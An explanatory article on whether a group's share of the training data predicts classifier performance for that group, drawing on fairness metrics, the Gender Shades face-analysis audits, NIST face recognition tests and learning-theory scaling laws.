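# The data proportionality hypothesis: does a group's share of the data predict how well a classifier works for it?

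## What exactly does the hypothesis claim?

The data proportionality hypothesis is the assumption that a group's share of the data predicts how well a classifier works for that group compared with others. A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories. For example, it might label a photograph of a skin lesion "malignant" or "benign", or a loan applicant "likely to repay" or "unlikely to repay". Modern classifiers learn from examples, which rarely represent all groups equally. If most of the faces, X-rays or loan files come from one group, it seems natural to expect the classifier to work best for that group.

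"Data proportionality hypothesis" is a label for a common assumption and has no identifiable author. Buolamwini (2017), in *Gender Shades*, the master's thesis behind a well-known audit of face-analysis software, wrote that for systems that learn from examples "data is destiny". Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, found the same idea in popular books, founding papers on algorithmic fairness and legislation such as the EU's AI Act, and argued that the field overemphasises it. People disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use similar words for different claims.

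### A small example

Suppose a hospital builds a skin-lesion classifier from 1,000 photographs, 900 of patients in group A and 100 of patients in group B. A group (or subgroup) is any part of the population defined by an attribute, such as sex, age, skin type, hospital or type of camera. A pathologist has labelled each photograph malignant or benign. The 1,000 photographs are the training set, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The hospital holds back another 200 photographs, 180 from A and 20 from B, as a test set to measure how well the classifier does on images it has not seen.

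Group B's count in the training set, written n_B, is 100. Its share, or allocation, written α_B, is 100/1,000, or 0.1. In general α_g = n_g/n, where n is the size of the dataset. Prevalence, written γ_g, is a fact about the world outside the dataset: the group's fraction of the people on whom the hospital will use the classifier. Say that 30 percent of the hospital's patients belong to group B, so that γ_B = 0.3. (Medical papers often use "prevalence" for how common a disease is. "Base rate" is the clearer term for that.)

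On the test set, the classifier correctly classifies 171 of the 180 photographs from group A (95 percent) and 16 of the 20 from group B (80 percent). Relative performance compares accuracies like these, and the gap here is 15 percentage points. Aggregate accuracy is 187 out of 200, or 93.5 percent. It is the average of the two group accuracies weighted by each group's share of the test set, so it is close to group A's accuracy. Reporting the two group accuracies separately is called disaggregated evaluation. If the hospital split its results by two attributes at once, the resulting groups, such as darker-skinned women, would be intersectional.

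If group B's photographs come from an old camera and many are too blurred for anyone to read, adding more of them will never bring the error on B below a certain level, called the error floor, δ_B. Allocation sensitivity is how much performance on B changes when the hospital keeps the total at 1,000 photographs but changes the mix, for instance to 500 from each group. A neural network converts each image into a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space. Latent separation is the distance between the two groups' points for images with the same label, comparing A's malignant lesions with B's malignant lesions and A's benign lesions with B's benign lesions.

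### Share, count and population

In a dataset of fixed size, a group's share and count rise and fall together, but across datasets of different sizes, a group can have a larger share and a smaller count. A set of 10,000 photographs with a 10 percent share for group B contains 1,000 photographs of B, while a set of 1,000 with a 50 percent share contains only 500. The classifier should work better for B with the larger set if count matters, and with the smaller set if share matters. *Representation Matters* (2021), the source of the notation above, models a group's error as depending on both its own count and the total. Adding 400 photographs of B to a set of 1,000 that already has 100 of them raises B's count to 500 and its share from 10 to about 36 percent, so if the classifier then works better for B, we can't tell which change was responsible. To isolate the share, experimenters keep the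 total fixed and swap photographs of one group for the other, so A loses as many as B gains.

"Under-represented" also has two meanings. Group B may have a smaller share of the training data than of the population (α_B is 10 percent and γ_B is 30 percent), or it may simply be the smaller group. If its share of the data were 30 percent, it would match the hospital's patients exactly and still be a minority of the training set. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, point out that a group making up 5 percent of the population is likely to get a less robust model even if the sampling is perfectly representative, because the model has so few examples of it. For a given training set, a group's prevalence in the population affects how many people bear the errors but not what the classifier learns.

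The word "representative" adds to the confusion. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces it through more than a century of use and finds no single meaning. It can mean typical, as when *Middletown*, a 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, presented the town as representative of American life while leaving its Black residents out of the results. It can also mean a proportionate miniature of the population, the sense the statistician Anders Kiaer meant when he proposed representative sampling in 1895. In 1934, Jerzy Neyman's work shifted the term from the sample to the sampling method. A disproportionate sample can still support sound estimates if the statistician knows each unit's chance of selection and can weight accordingly. In machine learning, the word can also mean coverage, or having enough data on every relevant group to predict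 well for its members. Buolamwini and Raji coined "user-representative" for sets with equal numbers from each group of users.

The hospital would buy different photographs depending on which of these meanings it used. A miniature of its patients would have 700 photographs of A and 300 of B, and a user-representative set would have 500 of each. Coverage doesn't require any particular ratio. Chasalow and Levy conclude that "representative" can rarely stand alone. If the hospital were told only to make its data representative, it would not know which set to collect.

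### Five claims under one name

| Claim | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Strict proportionality | Equal increases in share bring equal increases in performance | Going from 10 to 20 percent adds six points of accuracy, and going from 50 to 60 percent adds none |
| (b) Association | Groups with larger shares tend to have better performance | Across many groups and datasets, share and performance show no relation, or an inverse one |
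| (c) Causation | Raising a group's share, with all else equal, improves performance on it | An experiment varies the share alone and performance stays flat |
| (d) Explanation | An observed gap exists because the worse-served group is under-represented | The gap survives after the group has an adequate share |
| (e) Test share | A group's share of the test data also predicts its performance | The test mix changes, the classifier does not, and the group's accuracy stays where it was |

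Few people defend strict proportionality. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, so steady gains must eventually stop. Most people who speak of performance "reflecting" the data seem to mean that a group's share of the data is associated with how well the classifier works for it. *CheXclusion* (2020), a study of chest X-ray classifiers, tested for this association by correlating gaps in true positive rate (the fraction of sick patients whom the classifier correctly flags) with each group's proportion of the patients with a given diagnosis. It made 33 such comparisons and set a significance threshold of p < 0.0015 to allow for their number. It found a proportional relationship occasionally, but not uniformly across datasets and groups. This is poor support for a general rule, though an association may hold in particular cases.

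Testing whether a larger share of the data causes better accuracy for a group requires a controlled experiment. Vethman, Bouwman and Veenman (2025), in *Can Improved Data Representation Support AI for Health Equity?*, built training sets in which one group's share runs from 0 to 100 percent while the total size and the number of people with the disease stay constant. If the number with the disease varied, a change in accuracy could come from the base rate rather than the group's share. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, ran a similar experiment on images and text, keeping the total fixed and changing the share in steps of ten percentage points. With accuracy and share both on a scale from 0 to 1, the fitted slopes ranged from 0 (no effect) to 0.14. Some groups that were scarce in the original data gained nothing from a larger share, so the causal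 claim is true for certain groups but not for all.

The explanatory claim is stronger than the causal one. A larger share of the data might improve performance on group B by two points when the gap is fifteen. The causal claim would then hold, but under-representation would account for little of the gap. Suresh and Guttag describe two imaginary engineers who each collect more data on women to fix a model. The first has a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles, and the new images improve it. The second has a model that rates job candidates and seldom favours women. His new data changes nothing, because the model learns from human assessors' ratings and the new ratings come from the same kind of assessor.

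Share can be perfectly associated with accuracy without causing or explaining it. Suppose three clinics supply 60, 30 and 10 percent of the hospital's photographs, and the classifier is 95, 90 and 80 percent accurate on their patients, so the clinics rank the same on both measures. Suppose also that the smallest supplier is the poorest clinic, with the oldest camera, and that blur alone determines accuracy. When the hospital retrains the classifier on equal shares from each clinic, the accuracies don't change. Lack of money caused both the small number of photographs and their poor quality. An auditor could still use share to identify which clinic's patients fare worst, but a manager who wants to help those patients would need to buy a better camera.

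The test-share claim is the oddest of the five, since a group's accuracy is calculated only from its own test images. Adding a thousand test photographs of A would not change B's score of 16 out of 20. A small test share does make the result less certain, because with 20 photographs, a single one changes B's accuracy by five points. Accuracy can still correlate with test share, because developers usually split one collection at random, which makes the training and test shares nearly equal.

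How well a classifier appears to work for a group can also depend heavily on which of its members are in the test set. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) used two large chest X-ray collections and tested each collection's patients with the model trained on the other. The gaps between groups hardly changed, which suggested that the make-up of the test sets was producing them. The researchers then resampled the test patients to balance race while controlling for age and disease frequency. The models still did worse on Black patients for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), so the make-up of the test sets could not fully explain the gaps.

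### How the measure changes the verdict

All five claims are about "performance", and the answer can depend on how one measures it. Sensitivity, or the true positive rate, is the fraction of sick patients whom the classifier correctly identifies, and the false negative rate is the fraction it misses. Specificity is the fraction of healthy patients whom it correctly identifies as healthy. The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one.

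A dataset could contain 1,000 patients from each group, with 10 percent of the lesions malignant in group A and 50 percent in group B.

| Case | Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 80% | 95% | 93.5% | 20% |
| Group B, first classifier | 50% | 80% | 95% | 87.5% | 20% |
| Group B, second classifier | 50% | 92% | 95% | 93.5% | 8% |

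The first classifier catches 80 of A's 100 malignant lesions and clears 855 of its 900 benign ones, for an accuracy of 93.5 percent. For B it catches 400 of 500 and clears 475 of 500, so its accuracy is 87.5 percent, six points lower. The false negative rate is 20 percent for both groups. AUC is also equal if the scores for malignant lesions have the same distribution in both groups, and so do the scores for benign lesions. A second classifier has the same results for A, but for B it catches 460 malignant lesions and clears 475 benign ones. Its accuracy is equal for the two groups, yet it is two and a half times as likely to miss a malignant lesion in A as in B. If A held 90 percent of the training data, the first classifier's accuracy would seem to support the hypothesis, while the second's false negative rates would seem to be evidence against it.

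Real data show much the same pattern. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) reports high accuracy where the base rate was very high or very low and poor accuracy near 50 percent, while AUC stayed between 0.70 and 0.79 throughout. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports accuracies from 0.61 to 0.92 across patient groups picked out by an algorithm, with base rates from 0.08 to 0.61. Sensitivity differed significantly in 7 of 15 groups, specificity in 10 and accuracy in 11. An auditor who looked only at missed diagnoses would have ranked one group among the best served, because the classifier found nearly every enlarged heart in it, with a sensitivity of 0.984. But the classifier did so by flagging almost everybody in the group, and its specificity was 0.017.

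Other measures have their own biases. The area under the precision-recall curve is a popular score for rare conditions. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) proves that when base rates differ enough between groups, the single correction that raises this score most is in the group with the higher base rate. Small samples can also mislead. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) describes a model for predicting deaths that appeared, by both accuracy and AUC, to perform differently for Black and white patients from a public dataset. The gap was within the range of sampling error, and on the full dataset the model's quality was similar for the two groups.

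Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, give a more general reason not to expect equality. Even the best possible model, trained on representative data, will usually score differently on different groups. Suppose a certain kind of lesion turns out to be malignant half the time in every group. No classifier that sees only the lesion can be right about it more than half the time, so a group with more such lesions will have more errors. More photographs will not help, because these lesions look the same whether or not they are malignant. Of the simple differences between groups that Pfohl and colleagues consider, only one guarantees equal true and false positive rates. In that case, the disease looks the same in both groups, only its base rate differs, and the model does not use group membership.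 The first classifier in the table fits this case, and its accuracy still differs between the groups.

### Under-representing and misrepresenting a group

Keeling (2023), in *Algorithmic Bias, Generalist Models, and Clinical Medicine*, separates two assumptions common in medical writing on algorithmic bias. The "ontic" assumption is that algorithmic biases are measurable differences in performance between demographic groups. Keeling notes that people who accept this may still disagree about which models are biased, because some worry more than others about missing a disease rather than raising a false alarm. The "explanatory" assumption is that flaws in the training data typically account for these differences. On this view, worse performance for a group mirrors the way the data under-represent or misrepresent that group. Keeling takes the mirror metaphor from the US Food and Drug Administration,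 which warned in 2021 that learning systems are prone to "mirroring biases present in the data".

The proportionality hypothesis covers only the first of those two alternatives. Keeling's example of under-representation is a model that estimates stroke risk from HbA1c, a blood measure of long-term sugar levels. The link between HbA1c and stroke is stronger in women over 55 than in younger women. If the training data contain few women over 55, the model may apply the younger women's pattern to everyone and predict badly for the older ones. This mechanism depends on the two groups having different patterns, because if the link were the same at every age, the model could learn it from the younger women's data.

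Misrepresentation is a different problem, and Keeling describes several forms of it. A US care programme used health costs as a stand-in for health needs. Because less is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the model underestimated how sick Black patients were. Labels can also be wrong more often for one group, as with dementia screening tools that are less reliable for racial minorities. Records can be incomplete, since immigrants are more likely to receive care at several institutions and may drop out of long-term datasets. In the first two cases, a model could work poorly for a group even if that group had a large share of the data, and more data of the same kind would repeat the error.

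In *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of underrepresentation and label errors by introducing each deliberately and testing on clean data. For a model that predicts high incomes, the gap between men's and women's true positive rates was initially 0.08. Removing every woman from the training data raised it to 0.21. Relabelling one in five of the high-earning women as low earners had the same effect, and relabelling all of them raised the gap to 0.55. In a chest X-ray model, removing women from the training data raised the gap from 0.01 to 0.06, while changing all their positive labels to negative raised it to 0.48. These results show that a group's complete absence can matter less than errors in its labels. They don't establish which flaw does more harm in practice, because the flaws were artificial and researchers seldom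 know how many labels in a real dataset are wrong.

Keeling argues more broadly that the explanatory assumption comes from work on models with one task and one medical dataset. Language models such as BERT learn first from general text and only later, if at all, from medical records, so a group's share of the medical data is not its share of all the training data. Keeling imagines such a model predicting violence from psychiatric notes. Words like "resist" and "non-compliant" may be useful warning signs, but there is evidence that clinicians use them more often about Black patients, so the model may overpredict violence for those patients. This can happen even if the notes cover every group and all the labels are correct. Adding more notes on Black patients by the same clinicians would add more of the same wording.

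## What did audits of commercial face analysis show?

The best-known evidence for the data proportionality hypothesis comes from tests of software that labels photographs of faces male or female. Buolamwini tested four such programs in the 2017 thesis *Gender Shades*. In 2018, Buolamwini and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru published a shorter paper on three of them under the same title. In both studies, the programs made more mistakes on women than on men, and on darker-skinned people than on lighter-skinned people. Both also reported that two collections of faces from earlier research consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people. Together, these findings suggest but do not prove that the programs did badly on darker faces because they had learned from too few of them.

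### The benchmarks

A benchmark is a shared test set on which developers can compare their programs. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, released a face benchmark called IJB-A in 2015. It covered 500 public figures when Buolamwini examined it. Another benchmark, Adience, came out in 2014 and contains photographs of 2,284 people, taken from the image-sharing site Flickr. Buolamwini labelled one photograph of each person in both benchmarks by skin type, leaving out 90 people in Adience whose pictures were too unclear. IJB-A was 79.6 percent lighter-skinned and Adience was 86.2 percent. IJB-A was only 24.6 percent female, while Adience was 52.0 percent female because its creators had aimed for equal numbers of men and women.

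Buolamwini suggests several reasons for the low share of darker faces in Adience. Flickr's users may have been a fairly uniform group who mostly uploaded pictures of family and friends. Adience's creators also gathered the images with face-detection software, so any darker faces it missed would have been left out. In that case, the software's poor performance on a group would have caused the group's low share, which is the reverse of what the hypothesis proposes.

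IJB-A included only 22 darker-skinned women, too few for a reliable error rate. Buolamwini therefore built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments have many women, and the countries' populations are near opposite ends of the range of human skin colour. In the 2018 count, 44.6 percent of the people in the benchmark were women and 46.4 percent were darker-skinned.

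Buolamwini and Gebru chose skin type over race because people in one racial category can look very different, and because racial categories vary between countries. They used the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to assess the risk of skin cancer. Three people, including the two authors, labelled the portraits, and a dermatologist supplied the definitive skin types. The authors called types I to III "lighter" and types IV to VI "darker". With only two categories, a one-step labelling error matters only between types III and IV. They labelled sex by name, title and appearance, and used only two categories because the programs did.

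### Error rates by sex and by skin type

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini tested the three commercial programs, which Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold as online services. Her thesis also covers a free research program, the Adience classifier. The table gives the percentage of each group that each program mislabelled.

| Program | Document | Women | Men | Darker | Lighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
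| Microsoft | 2017 thesis | 10.5 | 0.9 | 10.3 | 0.9 |
| Microsoft | 2018 paper | 10.7 | 2.6 | 12.9 | 0.7 |
| Face++ | 2017 thesis | 21.4 | 0.9 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Face++ | 2018 paper | 21.3 | 0.7 | 16.5 | 4.7 |
| IBM | 2017 thesis | 19.6 | 5.5 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| IBM | 2018 paper | 20.3 | 5.6 | 22.4 | 3.2 |
| Adience classifier | 2017 thesis | 34.1 | 12.7 | 31.8 | 13.3 |

The thesis and the paper use the same set of portraits, but the thesis lists 596 darker-skinned people and the paper lists 589. In both, every program did worse on women and on darker faces, and darker-skinned women fared worst. The three companies later reduced their gaps.

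The 2018 paper describes its error rate as one minus the "positive predictive value". That term normally means the fraction of faces labelled female that are women, but the paper's numbers instead fit the fraction of women whom the program labelled correctly. If Microsoft's program mislabelled 10.7 percent of the women and 2.6 percent of the men, about 96.5 percent of the faces it labelled female were women. The paper gives that number under the heading "true positive rate". It seems to have swapped the two labels, which doesn't affect the comparison between groups.

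Photograph quality could also have produced the skin-type gap. The European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose than the African ones, and most of the darker-skinned people were in the African parliaments. The South African portraits made it possible to test this explanation, because they were as sharp as the European ones, had the most consistent lighting and included 88 lighter-skinned members. Buolamwini found that the gap remained among South Africans. IBM's program mislabelled 18.2 percent of the darker faces and 1.3 percent of the lighter ones, while Microsoft's mislabelled 10.4 percent of the darker faces and none of the lighter ones. Differences between the countries' photographs therefore cannot account for the whole gap. Cameras could still have contributed to it, since their default settings often expose lighter skin better, even in the same room.

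### The missing training data

These results show that the programs worked less well for some groups. Relating that to each group's share of the data requires knowing what the programs were trained on, which the companies did not disclose. Buolamwini and Gebru found no mention of training data in any of the three companies' documentation. Lighter faces predominated in IJB-A and Adience, but these are public benchmarks used by researchers. The companies' own collections may have had the same skew, but the audit could not measure it. It therefore could not test whether share and performance are correlated, let alone whether one causes the other.

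The authors suggest that darker skin may not be fully responsible for the errors, and that it may go together with facial shapes or styles of gender presentation that were rare in the training data. For example, a program that learned mostly from women with long hair might mislabel women from a country where most women wear their hair short. A group's share of the data would still matter, but the underrepresented group would be short-haired women. Adding long-haired, darker-skinned women to the training set would raise the share of darker faces without fixing the problem.

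One comparison in the thesis suggests that a large training set is not enough. Buolamwini expected all the commercial programs to beat the free Adience classifier, because companies can train on far more photographs than academic researchers. However, IBM's program was less accurate than Adience on the members from Senegal (69.4 against 71.1 percent) and Rwanda (67.1 against 74.7 percent). The exact differences are unreliable because there were only 149 members from Senegal and 75 from Rwanda, but IBM's program showed no sign of the expected advantage.

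### A test case: the Adience classifier

The Adience classifier is the only one of the four whose errors can be compared with groups' shares of the data. Levi and Hassner (2015), in *Age and Gender Classification using Convolutional Neural Networks*, designed its neural network to work with limited training data, evaluated it on the Adience benchmark and released it publicly. When Buolamwini describes her choice of programs, she doesn't say what the network was trained on. It was very probably trained on Adience, since researchers commonly train on one part of a benchmark and test on the rest, and she interprets its errors as those of a network trained on Adience.

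| Group | Share of Adience | Accuracy on the parliament portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52.0% | 65.88% |
| Men | 48.0% | 87.34% |
| Darker-skinned | 13.76% | 68.24% |
| Lighter-skinned | 86.24% | 86.72% |

The skin-type result is what the hypothesis predicts. Darker-skinned people made up less than a seventh of the dataset, and the classifier was 18 points less accurate on them. The results by country also fit the hypothesis. The classifier, which had been 85.9 percent accurate on Adience, scored 83 to 89 percent on each Nordic parliament but 69 to 75 percent on each African one.

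The result for sex does not fit the hypothesis. Women were slightly more than half of the dataset, yet the classifier was 21 points less accurate on them than on men, a larger gap than the one for skin type. Skin type doesn't explain the gap between women and men either. Lighter-skinned women and men had similar shares of Adience, 44.6 and 41.6 percent, but the classifier mislabelled 31.3 percent of the women and only 0.3 percent of the men. Buolamwini concluded that representation in training "may not be the only factor".

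Part of the explanation may be that sex is both the group being compared and the label being predicted. The program calculates a score for each face and labels it female if the score passes a threshold. If the threshold is too strict, the program will mislabel many women but few men. The Adience classifier leaned this way, mislabelling roughly 190 women and 90 men. A looser threshold would have produced fewer errors for women and more for men, with no change to the training data. The gap therefore depends on where the developers set the threshold as well as on how well the program distinguishes men from women. Buolamwini and Gebru complained that the commercial services did not let users adjust their thresholds, so nobody outside the companies could separate these two effects.

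A bias towards predicting "male" explains the skin-type gap less well. A strict threshold for "female" should have kept men in both groups of parliaments from being mislabelled, but the Adience classifier mislabelled 23 percent of the men in the African parliaments and none in the European ones.

This comparison covers only one classifier, and each group's share of its data is approximate. Buolamwini counted people, but a neural network learns from photographs, and some people may have supplied more photographs than others. The comparison also cannot show that scarcity caused the errors on darker faces. But a 21-point gap between two groups of nearly equal size shows that equal shares do not guarantee equal accuracy.

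### The Face++ exception

Face++ was the only program that did not perform best on lighter-skinned men. In the thesis, its accuracy was 99.31 percent on darker-skinned men and 98.97 percent on lighter-skinned men. The 2018 paper reports nearly the same result, with error rates of 0.7 and 0.8 percent respectively. If darker-skinned men were scarce in the company's training data, their small share did not come with lower accuracy.

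Face++ leaned towards "male" more than any of the other programs, mislabelling about 120 women but only 6 men. A program with such a lean will be right about nearly all men, whatever their skin type, so its results for men of different skin types deserve little weight.

The other reason is that the thesis's rates appear to count only the faces that each program detected. The percentages in Buolamwini's thesis imply that Face++ mislabelled 2 of about 290 darker-skinned men and 4 of about 388 lighter-skinned men. The benchmark contains 315 darker-skinned and 389 lighter-skinned men, so about 25 darker-skinned men and one lighter-skinned man apparently received no label. Many of these men were from Senegal, where the portraits varied more in pose and lighting. If a missing label counted as a failure, the failure rates would be about 9 percent for darker-skinned men and just over 1 percent for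 lighter-skinned men, and the exception would disappear.

Buolamwini and Gebru included Face++, a Chinese program, to see whether it would work best on different faces from those its American competitors handled best. Their benchmark included no members of Asian parliaments, so it could not test this directly. Face++ had the highest error rate of the three programs on lighter faces, which Buolamwini thought might reflect a focus on Asian faces. Studies of face recognition provide better evidence on the effect of a developer's location.

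### Do algorithms work best on faces from their own region?

Unlike a program that labels a face male or female, a face recognition program compares two photographs and calculates how similar the faces are. If the similarity score reaches a threshold, it classifies the photographs as showing the same person. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of one person.

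Psychologists have found that people recognise faces of their own race more accurately than others. *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Jiang and colleagues, 2011) looked for the same pattern in 13 algorithms from a 2006 competition. The researchers combined the scores of five algorithms from China, Japan and Korea into one "East Asian" algorithm, and the scores of eight from France, Germany and the United States into one "Western" algorithm. Both were tested on about 205,000 pairs of East Asian faces and 3.4 million pairs of Caucasian faces. At the low false positive rates that security systems need, the East Asian algorithm was more accurate on East Asian faces and the Western one on Caucasian faces.

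This reversal is more informative than a gap in a single algorithm. If one group's photographs were worse, or its faces were harder to tell apart, both algorithms should have been less accurate for that group. The algorithms must have differed in some way, and training data is an obvious candidate.

In a second experiment, Phillips and colleagues selected 40 pairs of faces from each group, matched for sex and age, and measured accuracy across all possible thresholds. This time both algorithms did better on Caucasian faces, although the gap was far larger for the Western algorithm. The researchers knew that all the developers had taken part in an earlier project whose faces were 70 percent Caucasian and 22 percent East Asian. They thought all the teams had probably trained on those faces, and that the East Asian teams might have added more East Asian faces of their own. This would explain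 why both algorithms did better on Caucasian faces and why the gap was smaller for the East Asian algorithm, but it is unconfirmed because nobody outside the teams had seen the training data.

In NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. They noted that others had often cited *Gender Shades* as evidence against face recognition, which it had not tested. Their main finding was that false positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by factors of less than 3. With good-quality photographs from immigration applications, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans.

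The exceptions were some algorithms from China, which had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on Caucasian ones. Grother and colleagues used the developer's location as a proxy for the racial make-up of its training data. Location can also reflect other differences, such as which faces a company tests its product on and which customers complain to it. The researchers trained no algorithms themselves. In NIST's news release, Grother called the results an "encouraging sign" that more diverse training data may lead to fairer outcomes, but said the study had not examined cause and effect.

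The results also depended on the type of error. In American police mugshots, Black people had the lowest false negative rates but elevated false positive rates. This can happen when an algorithm gives all pairs of faces from one group higher similarity scores, because a single threshold then accepts more of that group's true matches and more of its false ones. In lower-quality photographs from border crossings, false negatives were generally more common for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. Grother and colleagues attributed the difference in results between the two sets of photographs to image quality.

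### NIST's recent results

NIST still publishes results for new algorithms in *FRTE Demographics*, whose results table dates from March 2025. It reports that false negatives depend strongly on image quality, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin. False positives differ between groups even in good photographs, and NIST lists under-representation in the training data as one possible reason. If this is correct, a group's share of the training data should affect false positives more than false negatives.

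Some algorithms still have large gaps between groups. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, covers searches that compare one photograph with a whole database, called a gallery. The false positive rate is the fraction of searches for people not in the gallery that still produce a match. One algorithm's rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. Another algorithm's rate was at most three times its rate for Eastern European women in every group.

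These ratios depend partly on who is in the gallery, because each additional person offers another chance of a false match. NIST's gallery had about 94,000 East Asian women, 28,000 Eastern European women and 10,700 West African women. If false matches usually involve two people of the same sex and region, and each person in the gallery adds the same risk, East Asian women had 3.4 times as many possible false matches as Eastern European women, and West African women had 0.38 times as many. Adjusting for this would reduce the East Asian ratio from 200 to about 60 and raise the West African ratio from 19 to about 50. By this rough calculation, the algorithm was almost equally poor at telling women apart within each of these two groups, and most of the difference between 200 and 19 came from the gallery. A group's false positive rate gets worse as its share of the gallery grows, whereas the hypothesis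 predicts that it improves as the group's share of the training data grows.

Both algorithms searched the same gallery, so the gallery cannot explain why they differed so much. A more even training set might explain the difference, but so might other design choices. Developers give NIST finished algorithms to test, and the results alone cannot show which faces the developers trained them on.

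## What does learning theory predict about a group's share?

The audits of commercial programs measured errors on each group without access to the training data. Learning theory instead starts from the make-up of a training set and derives the error to expect on each group. In its simplest form, it predicts that the error on a group depends on the number of examples from that group, with diminishing returns as the number grows. The group's share matters mainly because it determines that number when the size of the dataset is fixed.

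### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's error into noise, bias and variance. Suppose the hospital with the skin-lesion classifier could collect 100 different training sets from the same population, train a classifier on each, and show all 100 classifiers a kind of lesion that turns out to be malignant 80 percent of the time. The best possible answer is "malignant", which is wrong 20 percent of the time, and this unavoidable error is the noise. Bias, in this statistical sense, is the error that arises when the majority of the classifiers disagree with the best answer. Variance is how often individual classifiers disagree with the majority. If 90 answer "malignant" and 10 answer "benign", the bias is zero and the variance is 10 percent.

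The average error on these lesions is 26 percent, not 30, because a classifier that doesn't give the best answer is sometimes right by chance. Chen and colleagues' formula includes weights that correct for this. Variance counts as negative where most classifiers are wrong, because the ones that disagree with the majority give the best answer. With these weights, a group's error is the sum of its noise, bias and variance, and the gap in error between two groups is the sum of the differences in these three parts.

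More photographs of the same kind mainly reduce variance, because classifiers trained on larger samples resemble each other more. Bias remains if the model is too simple to fit the true pattern, although some methods become more flexible as data accumulate. Noise also remains, and reducing it takes new information, such as the patient's medical history. Chen and colleagues prove that if two groups differ in noise, a model without such information can have equal expected errors on them only if it adds bias or variance to the best possible classifier.

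Changing the mix of groups can also change the bias. In Keeling's stroke example, where blood sugar matters more for older women, a model too simple to represent both age groups' patterns will more closely fit the pattern of whichever group supplies more of the data. Raising the older women's share would shift the fit towards their pattern, but doubling the dataset in the same proportions would not.

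Chen and colleagues examined three prediction tasks, and a different part of the error seemed to be largest in each. The first task was to predict from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Women were a third of the dataset, but the classifier made more errors overall on men, whose incomes also had higher estimated noise. However, it missed 45 percent of high-earning women and 39 percent of high-earning men. This gap in missed high earners shrank by 40 percent as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. Extrapolating the curves to unlimited data left a gap of about 4 points in false negatives and about 8 points in false positives, where the gap was already about that size.

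The second task was to predict deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they were about 3 percent of the data and white patients were 71 percent. Among patients with cancer, error rates ranged from 12 to 30 percent across ethnic groups. The researchers estimated that more notes would not help, and recommended collecting other information, such as laboratory results.

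The third task, predicting the star rating in a book review from its text, fits the hypothesis best. Books by women made up 18 percent of the reviews, and the mean squared error on them was 0.358, compared with 0.224 for books by men. The researchers estimated that with unlimited data the error would be almost the same for both. When they held the number of reviews of books by men at 1,939 and added reviews of books by women until the numbers were equal, the error for women fell well below the error for men. Adding reviews raised the number for women, their share of the data and the size of the whole dataset together, so the effects of the three can't be separated.

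### A scaling law for groups

A learning curve describes how error falls as the training set grows. For many kinds of model it follows a power law, falling steeply at first and then levelling off. Chen and colleagues gave each group its own curve, which depends only on the group's own count. *Representation Matters* adds a term for the size of the whole dataset:

error_g ≈ σ_g² n_g^(−p) + τ_g² n^(−q) + δ_g

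Only the group's own data can reduce the first term. Its size depends on σ_g², and the exponent p sets how quickly it shrinks as n_g grows. The second term shrinks as the total n grows, no matter which group the examples come from. The last term, δ_g, is the error floor, which combines the noise with any bias that would remain with unlimited data.

A simple case shows why both counts might matter. Suppose blood pressure rises with age at the same rate in two groups, but one group's readings are always higher by a fixed amount. Everyone's data help to estimate the effect of age, but only the group's own data help to estimate the fixed amount. If the hospital trained a separate model for each group, the second term would disappear. If group membership made no difference to the prediction and the model reflected this, the first term would disappear and the group's share would have no effect.

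### A worked example

In this example, σ² = 2 and p = 0.5 for both groups, the second term is omitted, and the floors are 2 percent for group A and 5 percent for group B. With 10,000 photographs split 90/10, group A has 9,000 and a reducible error of 2/√9,000, or 2.1 percent. Group B has 1,000 and a reducible error of 2/√1,000, or 6.3 percent. Adding the floors gives the first row of the table.

| Training set | Error on A | Error on B | Gap |
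|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 photographs, split 90/10 | 4.1% | 11.3% | 7.2 points |
| 10,000 photographs, split 50/50 | 4.8% | 7.8% | 3.0 points |
| 1,000,000 photographs, split 90/10 | 2.2% | 5.6% | 3.4 points |

A group with one-ninth the share of another has only three times the reducible error, because that error is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's example count. Strict proportionality therefore fails even in a model where only the group's own data can reduce its error. Raising B's share from 10 to 20 percent lowers its error by 1.9 points, but going from 50 to 60 percent lowers the error by only 0.25.

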